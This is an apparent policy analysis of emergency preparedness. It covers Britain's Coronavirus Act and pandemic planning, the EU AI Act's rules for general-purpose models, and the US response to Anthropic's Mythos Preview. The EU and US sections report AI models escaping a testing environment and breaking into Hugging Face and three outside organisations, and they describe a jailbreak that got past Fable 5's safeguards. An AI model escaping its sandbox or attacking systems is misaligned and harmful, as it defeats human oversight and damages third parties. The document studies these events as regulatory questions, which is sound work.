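Officials then used the flu bill as the basis for the coronavirus bill, as Hammond and Sweeney (2020) explained in *Covid-19*, a Cabinet Office briefing of 9 March. Departments had been asked to check whether measures they had rejected for influenza were now necessary, and what else a coronavirus might require. The new bill also included clauses from Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. These clauses let ministers demand information from food suppliers.

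The government introduced the bill on 19 March. The House of Commons passed it on 23 March and the House of Lords on 25 March, and it became law that evening. It was 347 pages long, according to New Law Journal.

Parliament can also move quickly without a draft, as it did with the cloning ban of 2001, but that law created only one offence. Officials would have struggled to write 347 pages from scratch in the seven weeks between Britain's first confirmed case and the bill's introduction. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told Parliament in October that the flu bill had let the government adapt its proposals rapidly (Hancock, 2020). He had been responsible for pandemic preparation, so he had a reason to advertise a success, but the March briefing confirms this part of his account.

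The Coronavirus Act let retired nurses return to work, relaxed the rules for registering deaths and postponed elections. The Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020* notes that the Act also helped the Treasury create its scheme for paying the wages of people who could not work. The Act was easier to end than the measures of 2009, which British officials had not agreed when to stop. Most of it expired after two years, ministers could switch many provisions off and on, and MPs were to vote on it every six months.

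However, ministers imposed England's lockdowns under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, not the Coronavirus Act, as the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) explains. Parliament had amended the 1984 Act in 2008, after the 2002–04 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), so that ministers could restrict people's activities in response to a threat to public health. The amendment did not specify a disease, so it covered Covid without redrafting.

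So ministers could have ordered a lockdown in England well before they announced one on 23 March. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 summary of findings, says that the lockdown was justified by then, but that governments needed it only because they had failed to act promptly. As with Lehman Brothers, officials had a legal power but still had to decide to use it.

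Both laws left Parliament with little control. By the committee's count, ministers made more than 100 sets of regulations under the 1984 Act in about a year, 86 of them by an urgent procedure that brought them into force before Parliament had approved them. Another committee found, according to Law Gazette, that the draft flu bill had never been published or examined by Parliament. Its MPs wanted governments to write emergency laws in advance and give Parliament the chance to examine them then. This would not have caused any delay in 2020, because the bill had been in preparation for almost three years. In the *Government response to the Lords Constitution Committee’s report on COVID-19*, ministers promised only to "always endeavour" to provide such opportunities.

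### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the Inquiry's first report, found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. The planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die without effective treatment. For the population of 2020, that meant

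67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

The strategy was mostly about coping with these deaths. It assumed that nobody could contain a new virus, so it did not consider how to suppress one, and it relied on people to follow advice voluntarily. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that the government turned to lockdown with no guidelines on when to impose it or what to expect from it.

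Part of the problem was that Covid behaved differently from the influenza in the plans. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that British preparations had not anticipated that people without symptoms could spread the virus. But Hancock argued to the Inquiry that planning for influenza was a smaller error than planning to live with a pandemic's effects instead of preventing them. This argument suits Hancock because it blames a policy he had inherited, but he had been health secretary for 18 months when the virus arrived.

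Britain had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak before the pandemic, but this was not enough to get the laboratories for mass testing built. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated 50 cases of MERS in England. The participants called for a plan to expand testing, a briefing on South Korea's experience and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never gave anyone responsibility for these actions, and nobody completed the Korean briefing. Public Health England took a "large scale" outbreak of such a disease to mean a few hundred cases, and it had no plan for mass testing.

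Ministers had also asked for some relevant work before the pandemic. In February 2017 a committee chaired by Theresa May, the prime minister, agreed that officials should consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, and should study more radical ways to control transmission. The new board left both out of its work plan. It then did not meet for a year from November 2018, while staff worked on Operation Yellowhammer. In June 2020 the government had still not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus, but in October Hancock told Parliament it had acted on all of them.

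By January 2020 the board had finished the draft bill but not the plans for extra capacity in hospitals and social care. A small team of lawyers can write a bill and keep it until it is needed, whereas spare capacity needs money and staff every year. A government that judges its readiness by finished documents will tend to complete the cheapest preparations first.

### A vaccine trial in nine weeks

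The fastest vaccine work used earlier research on other viruses. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein on their surface, which changes shape in the process. The most useful antibodies recognise the spike before it changes. Spikes made in a laboratory tend to change shape by themselves, so a vaccine containing them may train the immune system to recognise the wrong shape.

Scientists working on MERS published a solution in 2017. They replaced two of the amino acids that make up the spike protein, near where it bends, with a stiffer amino acid called proline. This held the spike in its original shape. The spike of the new virus was similar enough for vaccine designers to make the same change at the matching place.

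They also had a new way to deliver it, without the dependence on eggs that had slowed supply in 2009. An mRNA vaccine uses a molecule called messenger RNA to carry genetic instructions, which the body's cells follow to make the spike. When a new virus appears, the manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the production process. Moderna, an American company, had already run human trials of mRNA vaccines against several other viruses.

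Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design on 13 January, two days after the virus's genome was published. The company finished the first batch for trials on 7 February, and a volunteer in Seattle received the first dose on 16 March.

Testing the vaccine took much longer than designing it. The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine on 18 December, 277 days after that first dose, following a trial with about 30,000 participants. The 2009 influenza vaccine reached the public sooner, about five months after scientists discovered the virus. Regulators had decades of experience with influenza vaccines, but they had never authorised an mRNA vaccine for general use. Earlier research could save years of design work, but nobody could know from it whether this vaccine would protect people.

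The vaccine designers were also lucky in the type of virus. If it had belonged to a little-studied family, they would still have had the mRNA method but perhaps no stable protein to use it with. This was only partly luck, because WHO had already put two related diseases, SARS and MERS, on its list of diseases in urgent need of research. The list was useful without anyone having to predict the year of the next outbreak.

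Chatham House says that only large-scale vaccination sharply reduced the global death rate. It puts the official death toll at more than 7 million and gives estimates of total excess deaths ranging from 19.2 million to 36.3 million.

### The preparedness ranking

In October 2019, just before the pandemic, two American organisations published the Global Health Security Index. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* describes how the index used 140 questions to score 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and Britain second.

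Countries with higher preparedness scores did not seem to fare better. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the scores with deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020 and found a weak correlation of 0.31. Higher-scoring countries tended to report slightly more deaths rather than fewer. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published studies concluded that the Index had failed its first real test.

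Those comparisons were seriously flawed because well-prepared countries are better at counting deaths. Suppose Covid kills 1,000 people per million in each of two countries. The first has good laboratories and records 900 of those deaths, while the second records 300. The first country will look three times worse, although the two did equally well. Rich countries also tend to score highly and to have older populations, and older people were much more likely to die of Covid.

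*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both problems and for national income. It measured how much the death rate 300 days after a country's first reported case differed for each 10 per cent on the Index.

| Death rate used | Difference for each 10 per cent on the Index | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3 per cent higher | 7 per cent lower to 14 per cent higher |
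| Adjusted for under-reporting | 7 per cent lower | 17 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher |
| Adjusted for under-reporting and age | 10 per cent lower | 19 per cent lower to no difference |

Only the last result suggests that preparation helped, and it is barely statistically significant. The link was stronger at 100 days, when the fully adjusted death rate was 16 per cent lower. Of the abilities examined, detecting disease was most strongly associated with fewer deaths, which fits South Korea's experience with testing.

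Results also depended on the timing of the study. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the larger EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher index scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). This relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021 (−0.55). The virus may have reached well-connected countries first, and by 2021 differences in vaccination would also have affected the results.

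The early criticism of the Index was therefore too harsh, but we can infer little about any one country from a modest average benefit across many. The two highest-ranked countries had high death rates. Hallett observes that Britain had prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy.

### What carried over to an unexpected virus

| Preparation | Original purpose | Use in 2020 | Days after the genome |
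|---|---|---|---|
| Korean emergency approval law | Another outbreak like MERS | First commercial test, 4 February | 24 |
| Stabilised spike and mRNA method | Vaccines against other viruses | First human trial, 16 March | 65 |
| Draft flu bill | Severe influenza | Coronavirus Act, 25 March | 74 |
| Public health powers of 2008 | Any serious threat to health | English lockdown rules, 26 March | 75 |
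| British strategy of 2011 | Severe influenza | Abandoned | None |

The flu bill and the 2011 strategy both came from planning for influenza, but only the bill was much use. Most of its clauses dealt with problems that any severe pandemic would cause, such as sick staff and more bodies than mortuaries could handle. The strategy was based on the belief that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so it was little help once the government decided to try.

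Staff with relevant practice were useful even when they had prepared for something else. Former ministers told the Inquiry that Operation Yellowhammer had left the government with about 15,000 extra staff, larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. Hallett accepted some benefits, but the operation had also interrupted the work on pandemics. Capacity for one emergency can help in another only if somebody still maintains the specialised parts, such as laboratories.

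The health department has since said it will plan around core capabilities instead of particular diseases, and some researchers propose the same for AI emergencies. A Treasury official told the Inquiry that detailed plans for every contingency would be impossible with the department's resources. But general capabilities are harder to check than a finished plan, since nobody knows whether laboratories can expand until they try. Hallett recommended a national exercise at least every three years, with the scenario starting at the first outbreak. Exercise Cygnus had started in week seven of its imagined pandemic, so its participants never practised stopping the virus early.

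## The EU AI Act and the arrival of ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the European Union had been working on an AI law for 19 months. The draft regulated particular uses of AI, but people could use ChatGPT for almost anything. The EU had to adapt the draft to a technology it wasn't written for, much as Britain had turned an influenza bill into a coronavirus law in about two months in early 2020. Negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models about a year after ChatGPT's release. The EU could not enforce those rules until August 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

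### A law built around uses

On 21 April 2021, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, which sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. It banned a few uses outright, such as public authorities scoring citizens on their behaviour. For high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, it required risk management, suitable data, technical documentation and human oversight. Chatbots were mostly in the third level, where companies only had to tell people that they were dealing with a machine. All other uses were minimal risk and had no new duties. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* observes that regulators elsewhere were mostly issuing ethics guidelines and other non-binding advice.

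A system's risk level depended largely on the use its provider intended. This approach came from European product safety law, where it works well because the maker of a lift knows what the lift is for. A general-purpose chatbot has no such intended use, since one person may ask it for a poem and another may ask it to shortlist job applicants. Under the 2021 draft, OpenAI could probably have released ChatGPT with little more than a notice that it was a machine. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on the same model would have had to document how the model was trained and tested, although only OpenAI had that information.

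A European Parliament summary said the proposal contained a "single future-proof definition of AI". The definition held up fairly well, since ChatGPT was plainly AI, whereas the technique used to clone Dolly the sheep had fallen outside Britain's definition of an embryo. The problem was how the draft sorted AI systems by risk. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3a* objected that the Commission could add new high-risk uses only within areas fixed in advance. It also called for the law to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use a system, as well as what its maker intended.

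### Adding general-purpose models

To become law, the draft needed the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Some officials had seen the gap well before ChatGPT. The Council of the EU (2021) added an article on general-purpose AI systems in a compromise text. The article put few duties on the makers of these systems and placed most of them on whoever adapted a system to a regulated use.

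During 2022 the EU's governments moved towards regulating the makers of general-purpose AI systems too. Their formal position would have applied some of the high-risk rules to those systems that could be put to high-risk uses, but only after the Commission had worked out the details in a later act. The Council adopted this position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but the governments had settled the text before the release.

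In June 2023 the Parliament went further and proposed separate duties for foundation models, its term for large models that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Every provider would have to look for and reduce foreseeable risks, document the model and register it in an EU database. If the model generated text or images, the provider would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

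More than 150 European executives signed an open letter against these rules that month. In November, France, Germany and Italy also objected. They argued that the risk lay in how people used a model, so the law should regulate uses and leave the models themselves to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with the American labs. The three governments' argument is reasonable for harms such as unfair hiring, where an employer decides what to do with the tool. It works less well for a model that attacks another company while its own developer is testing it, because no customer is using it.

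Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The deal gave the Parliament binding duties on models and gave the three governments a law whose heavier duties applied to only a few companies. Those companies could use a code of practice to show that they complied.

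### The 10²⁵ threshold

The negotiators needed a way to say which models posed a systemic risk, and no accepted test of danger existed. They chose the amount of computation used in training. Under the wording in force, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For a sense of scale, suppose a lab has 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second, so they reach the threshold in

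10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A lab plans such a run in advance, so it knows before training starts whether the model will cross the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met (Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces the rule). A regulator can therefore learn about a model before it is finished, which few measures of capability could make possible.

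Computation provides this early warning but does not measure danger, just as the spread of influenza in 2009 did not measure its severity. A large model may be fairly harmless. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk.

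The opposite error, a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, is worse for safety. One way this can happen is that researchers keep finding methods that get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations when negotiators made their deal would need an eighth as many three years later, or 1.25 × 10²⁴. That is far below the threshold, and the lab with 10,000 chips could train the model in less than four days.

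A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's ability without repeating the work that produced it. Other gains come after training. Reasoning models do better when they have longer to work on a problem, and a model connected to a web browser and a programming environment can do things it cannot do alone. This extra computation is not training, so it does not count toward the threshold.

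Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission can do this without a new Act, although the Parliament and the Council can object. In July 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵.

Whether the Commission should lower or raise the 10²⁵ threshold is unclear. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a given level of danger now takes less computation. But the largest training runs have also grown, so more and more models exceed the threshold, and the Commission would need to raise it if it wanted to concentrate on the frontier.

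### Designation and the scientific panel

The Commission can also decide to designate a model that the threshold misses as a systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results, degree of autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. These criteria cover most of the ways around a compute threshold. But while the threshold applies automatically, designation requires somebody to notice the model, collect evidence and make a decision that the provider may contest.

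A panel of independent scientists is supposed to help the European Commission notice risky models. According to the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then use its investigative powers, but it doesn't have to. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* adds that a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert. With 60 members that means 31 votes, which is a high bar for an early warning. By contrast, the American network that watched for Soviet atomic tests sent up more aircraft whenever a single filter paper exceeded a set reading.

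The panel also started late. The duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until a year later. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so for the first ten of those twelve months there was no panel to send alerts.

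### The AI Office and the Code of Practice

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. In June 2026 it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, gave these figures to a member of the Parliament who had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Forty specialists is a small team to supervise several labs that each release new models every few months. But the EU hired them before it had any powers for them to use, which is the right order if hiring is slow.

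The Act states the duties on systemic-risk models in general terms, and a Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts wrote the Code with comments from about a thousand participants and finished it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties applied. A lab that signs the safety chapter agrees to say in advance what level of risk it will accept, to test its models against that level, and to report serious incidents within fixed periods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

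Experts can revise a code much faster than the EU can amend a law, so a code was a sensible place for rules about testing methods that may soon be obsolete. A code is also weaker than a law. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a presumption of compliance. It also removed the Commission's power to approve codes by a formal legal act.

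### From agreement to enforcement

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to investigate those providers and fine them |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
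| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

If the release of ChatGPT counts as the warning, the EU took 44 months to respond with enforceable rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators took 12 months to reach a deal, and lawyers, translators and the formal votes took another 8. The remaining 24 months passed after the Act was in force. Companies needed some of that time to learn their duties and the AI Office needed some to hire, but the rules already bound the labs by the second year. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* points out that the enforcement powers arrived days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation.

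The regulation that sets out the procedure for using these powers took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how providers must give access to their models, how the Commission picks outside experts, and how it conducts cases that may end in a fine.

The high-risk rules, the core of the 2021 proposal, were delayed much longer. The Omnibus cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons. The Commission had wanted the rules to start only once the standards were ready, a pre-agreed trigger that would have delayed the rules for as long as the standards were late. Legislators replaced this trigger with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Companies now know when they must comply, though the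 standards may still not be ready by then.

The chapter that negotiators added late began to apply on schedule, but the high-risk rules, which they had worked on since 2021, did not. The most likely reason is that the late chapter needs one office in Brussels and a voluntary code, while the high-risk rules need detailed standards for many industries and working authorities in 27 countries.

The Omnibus passed quickly by EU standards. The Commission published the package on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the AI part was in force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months later. Legislators had a hard deadline, because the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied six days after that. They also used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems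 built for this purpose, as well as systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban by saying it intended a different use, which is the change ALLAI had wanted for high-risk systems.

### The first investigations

The first test of the new powers concerned the hacking incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI's models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both labs. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.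 Without the powers it gained in August, the Office could only have asked the labs to volunteer more.

On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel, then four months old, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes the event as a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones.

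On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. If it finds that a company broke the rules, it can fine that company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

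### Does the Act cover a lab's own tests?

Some lawyers think the Commission has no case, because both incidents happened during testing. They have two good arguments from the Act's text. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The Act's opening chapter, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, also exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market.

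The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which probably helps the Commission less than it seems to, even though the attack was on a real company. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Neither lab intended its model to attack a company, so the idea of intended purpose again fits the technology badly.

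The people who spoke to Bloomberg argued more convincingly that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The reference to development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. A lab could answer that the duty begins only when a model goes on sale, and then covers risks from its earlier development.

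Much may depend on which models were involved. If a lab was testing a model it already sold in Europe, an exemption for work before release gives it little protection. An unreleased model is a harder case for the Commission. European courts consider a law's purpose, but this exemption has its own purpose, which is to keep regulators from controlling research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had already warned that the Act's research exceptions often fail to match how AI researchers work, and that the law could catch ordinary academics by accident.

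### Did the early draft help?

The existing draft saved time. If the Commission had first proposed the law on the day ChatGPT appeared, and the law had then moved at the same pace, the EU would have had enforcement powers in March 2028 instead of August 2026. Writing the proposal would have added further delay. The bill also already had negotiators, deadlines and political momentum. Governments that disliked the rules on models could not easily block them without losing the rest of a law they had spent two years on.

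The time saved may be less than 19 months. The rules on general-purpose models fill only a few articles, and the Omnibus shows that the EU can pass a fairly complex AI law in about eight months when it has to meet a deadline. A short law on the largest models, proposed in early 2023, might have entered into force before the Act. But the Omnibus mostly gave companies more time, which is easier to agree on than new duties. The dispute of November 2023 suggests that a separate law on models would have met strong opposition, and negotiators would have had no other provisions to trade for support.

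The draft also fixed a structure that suits products, in which most duties begin when a company puts something on the market. This is sensible for a lift, which is harmless while it is being designed. But a capable model can do harm before anyone sells it, and in 2023 the negotiators added their new chapter to the old structure without fully dealing with this problem. Starting from scratch would have given them a better chance to regulate development directly, but few people in Brussels were asking for that at the time, so a new law might well have had the same gap.

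On balance, the early draft probably helped. Because of it, the EU had a staffed office and the legal power to demand answers within weeks of the first serious incidents, and its legislators can amend the research exemption if the courts read it broadly. The two-year delay between the Act's entry into force and its enforcement against the labs is harder to defend, because the EU chose it in 2023, a year after ChatGPT had shown how quickly the technology could make a draft outdated.

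## Claude Mythos Preview and the US government's response

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The company gave selected organisations early access so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. The United States had no law like the EU's AI Act, so its government had to improvise. On 2 June President Donald Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for testing new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two newer Anthropic models off the market.

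### What the model could do

To break into a computer, a hacker usually has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Few people are good at either. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine.

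Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful, but the British government's AI Security Institute also reported a real improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated cyberattacks that need many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

There had been some warning. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points to a marked improvement in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, about two months before Mythos Preview. In November 2025, the British institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied yearly increase from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos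 becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Some security professionals thought the alarm was exaggerated. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the feared surge in hacking had not happened. The lack of a surge was weak evidence about the model's abilities, because so few people could use it.

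Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is a more careful test. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into a single index and compares Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone extrapolating the trend would have expected a model this capable in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

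Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the scores were close because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and because several of the older benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. In one of the British institute's harder simulations, the partners' version completed the whole attack in three out of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

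Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was better at finding flaws, because the benchmarks for this had all become too easy. Instead, it counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded publicly. In April the count was 2.4 times its 2025 level, and in May it was 3.6 times. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they were also searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

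Results from curl, a widely used data-transfer program, support this doubt. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. However, those tools may have left little for any model to find. A company that had never searched its code with AI would probably have gained more.

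Mythos Preview could save defenders time even without finding more flaws. It could often prove that a flaw was real by writing a working exploit, so engineers had fewer false alarms to investigate, and it was better at judging which flaws were serious. The same skill would also save attackers time.

### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to give defenders a head start. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, received the model first, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source software security. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

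Anthropic said it wanted to make models of this kind generally available once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous uses. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, it decided that its safeguards met that standard and released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of trusted defenders.

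Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. The main danger was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on this problem in the month before the launch. It also had the American and British governments and several private groups attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

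Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough. The testing gave the company some reason to change its mind. But it also earned money from a public release, and nobody outside the company had to agree that the safeguards were ready or that the partners had repaired enough software.

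### A voluntary scheme

The government had some capacity to test models before Mythos Preview appeared. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 May it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*. Under these agreements, developers could give the government versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

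The White House briefly considered a licensing regime for the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. It chose a voluntary scheme instead, and debate turned to how long the government should have a model before anyone else. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. The White House abruptly postponed the signing in late May. Trump signed the order on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, with a limit of 30 days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the signed and postponed versions nearly identical.

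The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Their developers can then offer the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

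The order outlined a pre-agreed trigger, but the threshold would not be set until about 1 August. The order also set up a clearing house where government and industry would share newly found flaws and coordinate repairs, but its funding was uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it. It also warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

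Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the signing, so the government had to decide how to respond before the scheme was written.

### The export-control letter

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own employees and people living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

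The reason was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' disagreement over how serious this was. David Sacks, until recently Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the fault or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no lab could release a new model.

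Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tested the claim, it found that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write one exploit, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could write it too. If these results are right, the government removed a product because of an ability that people could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but the government published no evidence against its results.

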